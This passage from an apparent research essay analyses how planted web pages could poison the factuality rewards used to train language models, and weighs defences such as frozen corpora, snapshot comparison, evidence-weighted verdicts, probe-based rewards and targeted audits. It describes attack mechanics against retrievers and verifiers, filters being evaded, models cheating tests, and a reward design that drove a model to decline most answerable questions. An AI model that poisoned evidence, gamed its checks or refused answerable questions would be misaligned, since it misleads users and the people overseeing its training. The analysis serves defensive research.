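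A verifier can instead ask where a story first appeared, the question that revealed the Sean Connery letter to be a joke. But an attack like Fact2Fiction can plant a false answer to that question. The attacker can invent a respectable origin, but can't make the named publisher's site confirm it without gaining access to that site. Checking the publisher's site is slow and works only if the publisher keeps its pages online.

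## What can a training team do that a public fact-checker cannot?

A public fact-checker has to answer whatever claim someone sends it, usually within seconds and using that day's web. A team computing a factuality reward chooses its own prompts, can wait hours for a verdict, and can leave a claim out of the reward. The team can therefore use defences that a public service can't, though researchers have tested very few of them against planted pages.

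### Freezing the evidence before writing the prompts

Chen, Asai and colleagues chose public prompts before saving their evidence, which gave an attacker a chance to prepare. A training team could instead save the evidence first and write the prompts afterwards, so an attacker would have to guess the questions before they were written. The saved copy would still contain pages already planted for other reasons, such as the Pravda network's.

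A search engine's date filter doesn't freeze the evidence. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran searches for about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes, using date filters to request only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one result contained major information from after that date. At least one result gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A language model did the scoring, and its scores matched human labels in 76% of a checked sample.

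Some of these pages had changed since publication but kept their old dates. Others had old text beside a list of new stories. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. An attacker could exploit unreliable dates like these by adding a falsehood to an old page or putting an old date on a new one.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend using stored, time-stamped copies of pages, though they didn't test this. A training team also has to freeze the search ranking, because later events can affect how old pages are ranked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022, that gave prominence to articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel-Hamas conflict only in 2023. If a team stores pages but lets Google rank them, an attacker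 might be able to promote an old page after the pages are stored.

A team that runs its own search index avoids this problem but loses Google's defences against spam. The retrievers in the PoisonedRAG tests ranked planted text highly based on its wording alone. A frozen corpus with its own index is harder to get a page into, but a planted page already in it may rank more easily.

The main drawback of the freeze is that facts go stale. If an office changes hands after the freeze, the verifier will reject a correct answer that names the new holder. The team can avoid most such errors by asking only about matters settled before the freeze, but then the reward can't improve the model's accuracy on recent events.

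### Fewer sources and more than one date

Limiting the evidence to an encyclopedia and official registers excludes pages that strangers publish on their own sites, but not false edits to the encyclopedia. ADMIT's success on FEVER also shows that a corpus of Wikipedia text gives no protection once it contains planted passages.

A public fact-checker with so few sources would often have to answer "not enough evidence". A training team can drop the prompts that its sources don't cover, so the policy isn't penalized for true claims that those sources can't confirm. But the policy then gets no factuality training on subjects like small firms or minor officials, where it may need that training most.

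Comparing snapshots from different dates could catch some false edits. If a Wikipedia article gives Nvidia's founding year as 1993 in January and June but 1995 in March, the team can withhold the reward for that claim or check the edit history. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of articles in one snapshot. If success in each snapshot were independent, the attacker could poison only about 0.4% of articles in both of two snapshots. Success wouldn't be fully independent, because a false date that no editor notices can survive in every snapshot.

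Comparing snapshots doubles the searching and also flags honest updates. In the date-filter study, about a third of the retrieved pages contained information from after the cutoff, though the study used forecasting questions, which concern unusually fast-moving subjects. The text alone can't show which changes are honest. In one test, *EchoSpec* rewrites the passage that states the answer and counts the new answer as correct because the change represents a genuine update, but a forged edit would look the same. No published experiment appears to have tested snapshot comparison against poisoning.

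### Withholding the reward when sources conflict

VeriScore gives claims with conflicting evidence the same "unsupported" label as claims with missing evidence, and so penalizes them. A training team could instead label the two cases separately and leave disputed claims out of the calculation.

Each of the eight Nvidia histories in the earlier example has ten claims, including one unrelated error. If planted pages put the founding year in dispute and the team excludes that claim from scoring, every answer has eight of its nine remaining claims supported and earns 0.89, the same as an answer that leaves out the year. The policy therefore doesn't learn the false year, and it doesn't learn to stop mentioning the year, as it would if the dispute counted against the answer.

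Small differences in reward can still cause trouble. Suppose one of the 1995 answers has unusual wording, and its search returns only planted pages. The verifier finds no conflict and supports the claim, so this answer earns 0.90. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that lead of 0.01 into an advantage of +2.65, compared with about +0.01 without the division.

*EchoSpec* proves a similar result for a reward that gives 0 for declining to answer and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. In a group with only these two outcomes, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels $\lambda$, so a small penalty has the same effect as a large one. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a model trained this way declined to answer 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. A team that withholds rewards should therefore subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

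The team can also compare verdicts across the group of answers. If the verifier supports 1993 in one answer and 1995 in another, at least one verdict must be wrong, and the team can withhold both. A public fact-checker that sees a single claim cannot make this comparison unless it generates the alternatives itself.

Withholding has several drawbacks. One planted page can remove a true claim from training, and a policy that already outputs 1995 gets no correction. Disputed claims also go unpenalized, so a policy might learn to fill its answers with them. The method doesn't help in a data void, where only the planted pages address the claim. It can also miss planted passages that, like some of ADMIT's, seem to update the genuine evidence instead of contradicting it. No one has published a test of any of this against planted evidence.

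### Weighting verdicts by their evidence

A team could give doubtful claims less weight instead of dropping them. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring how much a verdict depends on its best piece of evidence. If a verifier approves a claim merely because it sounds plausible, removing the relevant sentence should hardly change the score.

GPT-4o splits the policy's reasoning into atomic facts and records which tokens state each one. For each fact, a small verifier reads Wikipedia snippets and gives a support score $h$ between 0 and 1, which the method rescales to $r = 2h - 1$. It then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and scores the fact again, which gives $\tilde r$. The change $\Delta = |r - \tilde r|$ determines a weight,

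$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta - \mu)/\tau}},$$

where $\mu = 0.16$ is the median change in a calibration sample and $\tau = 0.2$ controls how sharply the weight rises. The fact contributes $w \cdot r$ to the reward.

The method also changes the advantage of the tokens that state the fact. If the whole answer has advantage $A$, those tokens get

$$\bar A = (1-w)A + w\,r\,|A|.$$

A well-supported fact can thus get a positive update inside a below-average answer, and a refuted one a negative update inside a good answer.

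In a pilot with three verifiers, verdicts with a larger $\Delta$ agreed with human labels more often. Xie and colleagues then trained two models with three billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions and a set of mathematics problems. Averaged over four hallucination tests, the Qwen model scored 25.4, against 23.6 for the best rival method and 23.2 for ordinary GRPO on the same data. Setting every weight to 1 lowered the score to 24.4, so the reliability weights added about one point, a modest gain. They didn't test the method on poisoned evidence.

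Poisoning could make these weights work against the developer, though this is an inference from the formulas, and the scores below are invented. Suppose a single planted sentence supports 1995, and the verifier gives the claim $h = 0.95$, or $r = 0.9$. Without that sentence, $h$ falls to 0.10. Then $\Delta = 1.7$, the weight is almost exactly 1, and the false claim contributes 0.9.

Now suppose five genuine sentences support 1993, again with $h = 0.95$. Removing one lowers $h$ only to 0.94 because four remain. Then $\Delta = 0.02$, the weight is 0.33, and the true claim contributes 0.3. The false claim would contribute three times as much because only one sentence supports it.

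Five planted copies would also get a weight of 0.33, so the method discourages flooding. But an attacker could plant just one page, which is less work. FARCA also applies the verdict directly to the tokens that state the year. In an answer with an advantage of −1, the tokens for "1995" would get about +0.9. The other claims in a long answer would therefore dilute a corrupted verdict less than they would under an ordinary reward.

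Research on detecting attacks supports part of this inference. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) argue that when only a few retrieved passages are planted, those passages must have a disproportionate influence on the model's answer for the attack to succeed. Their filter removes passages to which the model gives unusually high attention. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that attention collapses onto planted documents and that poisoned outputs can look more confident than clean ones. Both teams treat a dominant passage as a warning sign, whereas FARCA treats a verdict as more reliable when it depends on one sentence.

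The comparison isn't exact, because attention is only a rough measure of influence and FARCA removes a sentence instead. The filters would also treat a true claim with a single source as suspect. Choudhary and colleagues assume that at least two genuine passages support the correct answer. Attacks designed to evade their filter still succeeded up to 35% of the time.

A team could adapt FARCA to test whether the verdict changes a lot when all the evidence is removed, but only a little when any one publisher's pages are removed. Favoring verdicts that pass this test would reduce the weight of a lone planted page, but also that of a good page that is the only source for a true claim. An attacker with several apparently unrelated sites could still pass the test. FARCA's own experiments already had some protection, since each question came with fixed Wikipedia snippets and part of the reward came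 from an answer key.

### Rewards from inside the model

A training team can also use a reward that needs no web evidence during the training run. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, which may reveal doubt about a claim that the model's text states confidently.

The team had Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, write long answers to questions from a set of about 20,000. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the factual claims and used web search to label each one as supported or hallucinated. The team trained one probe to find claims and another to predict these labels. When the second probe flags a claim, the model being trained must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, trained on further Gemini labels, score the retractions and corrections, and these scores are the main part of the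 reward. The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the model being trained to raise its score just by changing its own activations.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the policy making fewer errors unaided. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which apparently made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The full system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and chose among them. The trained policy alone made about as many claims as before, so it didn't improve by saying less.

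A training team can collect labels from Gemini with web search, train small probes on them, and then use the probes to compute rewards. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps this way cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Once the probes are trained, a new web page can't change the reward, so an attacker would have to act while Gemini is collecting labels. Even then, a few wrong labels about Nvidia probably wouldn't teach a small probe anything specific about Nvidia, because it learns a general sign of doubt from many subjects, though nobody has tested this.

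The probes also make errors. With corrections inserted into the text, about 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations, but they caught only 56% of all hallucinations. They are also likely to miss a falsehood that the model has learned with high confidence. If Gemma had learned from planted text in its pretraining data that Nvidia was founded in 1995, its activations might show no uncertainty. This reward therefore shifts the risk from the search results to the pretraining data. The final evaluation used the same Gemini setup that produced the labels, so it could repeat their mistakes.

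Prasad and colleagues found no sign that their policy had learned to evade the probes, but they caution that longer training might change this. They also suggest calling a more expensive verifier when a probe's output is uncertain. Disagreement between the web pages and the probe might be a more useful signal of poisoning. If the pages support 1995 but the probe detects strong doubt, the team could withhold the reward and have a person check the claim.

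### Auditing what the reward approves

An audit checks a sample of approved answers against a separate source, because the training team can't tell from its records which ones are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* tests this with a small model that had to replace a string of digits according to rules, while the verifier checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. When audits labeled a random quarter of the accepted answers as correct or incorrect, and those labels were used to train the model away from the errors, accuracy reached 95.2%.

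That model could use one trick on every question, so each label gave information about all the others, but a planted page affects only one fact. In the earlier example of a claim raised by 100 prompts, the pages changed 80 of 800,000 verdicts. A person who checked 1,000 verdicts at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the changed ones, and checking a quarter of all the verdicts would mean checking 200,000.

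The choice of what to check therefore matters. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with the groups in which the fewest answers passed, where a wrongly approved answer does the most damage. If one answer in eight passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65; if seven pass, each gets only +0.38. In a programming task where about a quarter of the answers initially cheated the tests, this method brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps. Auditing groups in random order used about twice as many checks and left cheating at 36% to 52% late in training.

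The size of the penalty also matters. In the fully reversed Nvidia example under the binary reward, the two false 1995 answers earn 1 and the six true ones earn 0. If an audit lowers the false answers' reward to 0, all eight tie and the policy learns nothing from them. Li and colleagues would instead give the false answers −1, which restores the advantages that correct verdicts would have produced.

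*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found random audits about as efficient as targeted ones, but it chose targets differently, so the two results don't directly conflict. It also found that frequent, mild penalties worked better than rare, severe ones, because severe penalties on a few answers let those answers dominate each update.

To find poisoned facts, a training team could look for claims that the policy makes much more often than it did when training began. For example, the team could notice a sharp rise in answers giving the year as 1995 without knowing which year is right. The rise could also mean that the policy has corrected an earlier mistake, so someone would still have to check the claim. This idea is untested, as are audits of poisoned evidence in general.

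In the code and digit tasks, programs could establish the right answer, but a human auditor who searches the web may read the same planted pages as the verifier. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence, such as company filings or older archives. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite $4 per answer for human checking, so checking 1,000 answers would cost $4,000. Audits can also estimate the error rates needed for Cai and colleagues' noise corrections, but those rates are averages and would not reveal a single poisoned topic.

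### Poisoning a private copy first

A team can measure much of its exposure before training by planting known false pages in its own corpus. *EchoSpec* offers the nearest model. It adds, deletes or rewrites passages in a private copy of 21 million Wikipedia passages while search agents answer questions from it. A version for verifiers could use these conditions:

| Change to the evidence | What the change would reveal |
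|---|---|
| Add one passage with the false claim | Whether a single planted page changes the verdict |
| Add eight rewordings of the false claim | The effect of repetition |
| Add eight rewordings of the true claim | How much the extra text alone changes verdicts |
| Rewrite the genuine passage | Exposure to a false Wikipedia edit |
| Delete the genuine passage | Whether the verifier admits that it lacks evidence |

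The true and false passages should differ only in the answer they give. Otherwise a verifier might react to the style of the planted text. The team should separately count false support, false refutation and changes to "not enough evidence", and record which passages the verifier read.

That record can show where a verifier fails. In *EchoSpec*'s tests, eight false passages overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that agents had previously got right. In a closer look at three agents, the rate was 25% to 34% when the agent had retrieved the genuine passage and 70% to 85% when it hadn't. For agents like these, finding the genuine passage would help more than judging the evidence better. Another verifier might fail at a different point, so each team would have to test its own.

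The next step is to train two copies of a small model, one on clean verdicts and one on poisoned verdicts. The chosen falsehoods should be ones that the model already states occasionally. Some should appear in one prompt and others in ten or a hundred, to show how much repetition it takes for the model to learn a falsehood. The team would then ask both models new questions about each fact and count how often each model repeats the falsehood, gives the truth or avoids the subject. Removing the planted pages and continuing the training would show whether the poisoned model recovers.

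*EchoSpec* doesn't answer these questions, because it bases agents' rewards on answer keys rather than a verifier's verdicts. It does show that training can change how a model responds to planted text. After ordinary training on clean evidence, eight false passages overturned 68% of correct answers, up from 59% before. After training that included altered evidence, they overturned 29%, although the agents still answered only 17% of questions correctly with those passages present. Results from three training runs varied by several points, so comparing a single pair of models would not be enough.

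Mistakes in the planted data could also mislead the team. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) describes training on 1,300 questions with deliberately contaminated search results. An audit after training found that the program that built the data could replace a sentence supporting the right answer with one that didn't. In a poisoning test, this error would make the verifier look more vulnerable than it is, so people should check the planted and genuine passages before training begins.

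A private test can measure how often a poisoned page that the verifier retrieves changes its verdict, and whether a small model learns from the error. It can't measure how often Google would return such a page, and a larger model may learn differently. Even so, it would measure the least certain step in the argument about poisoned rewards, using equipment that the factuality teams already have.
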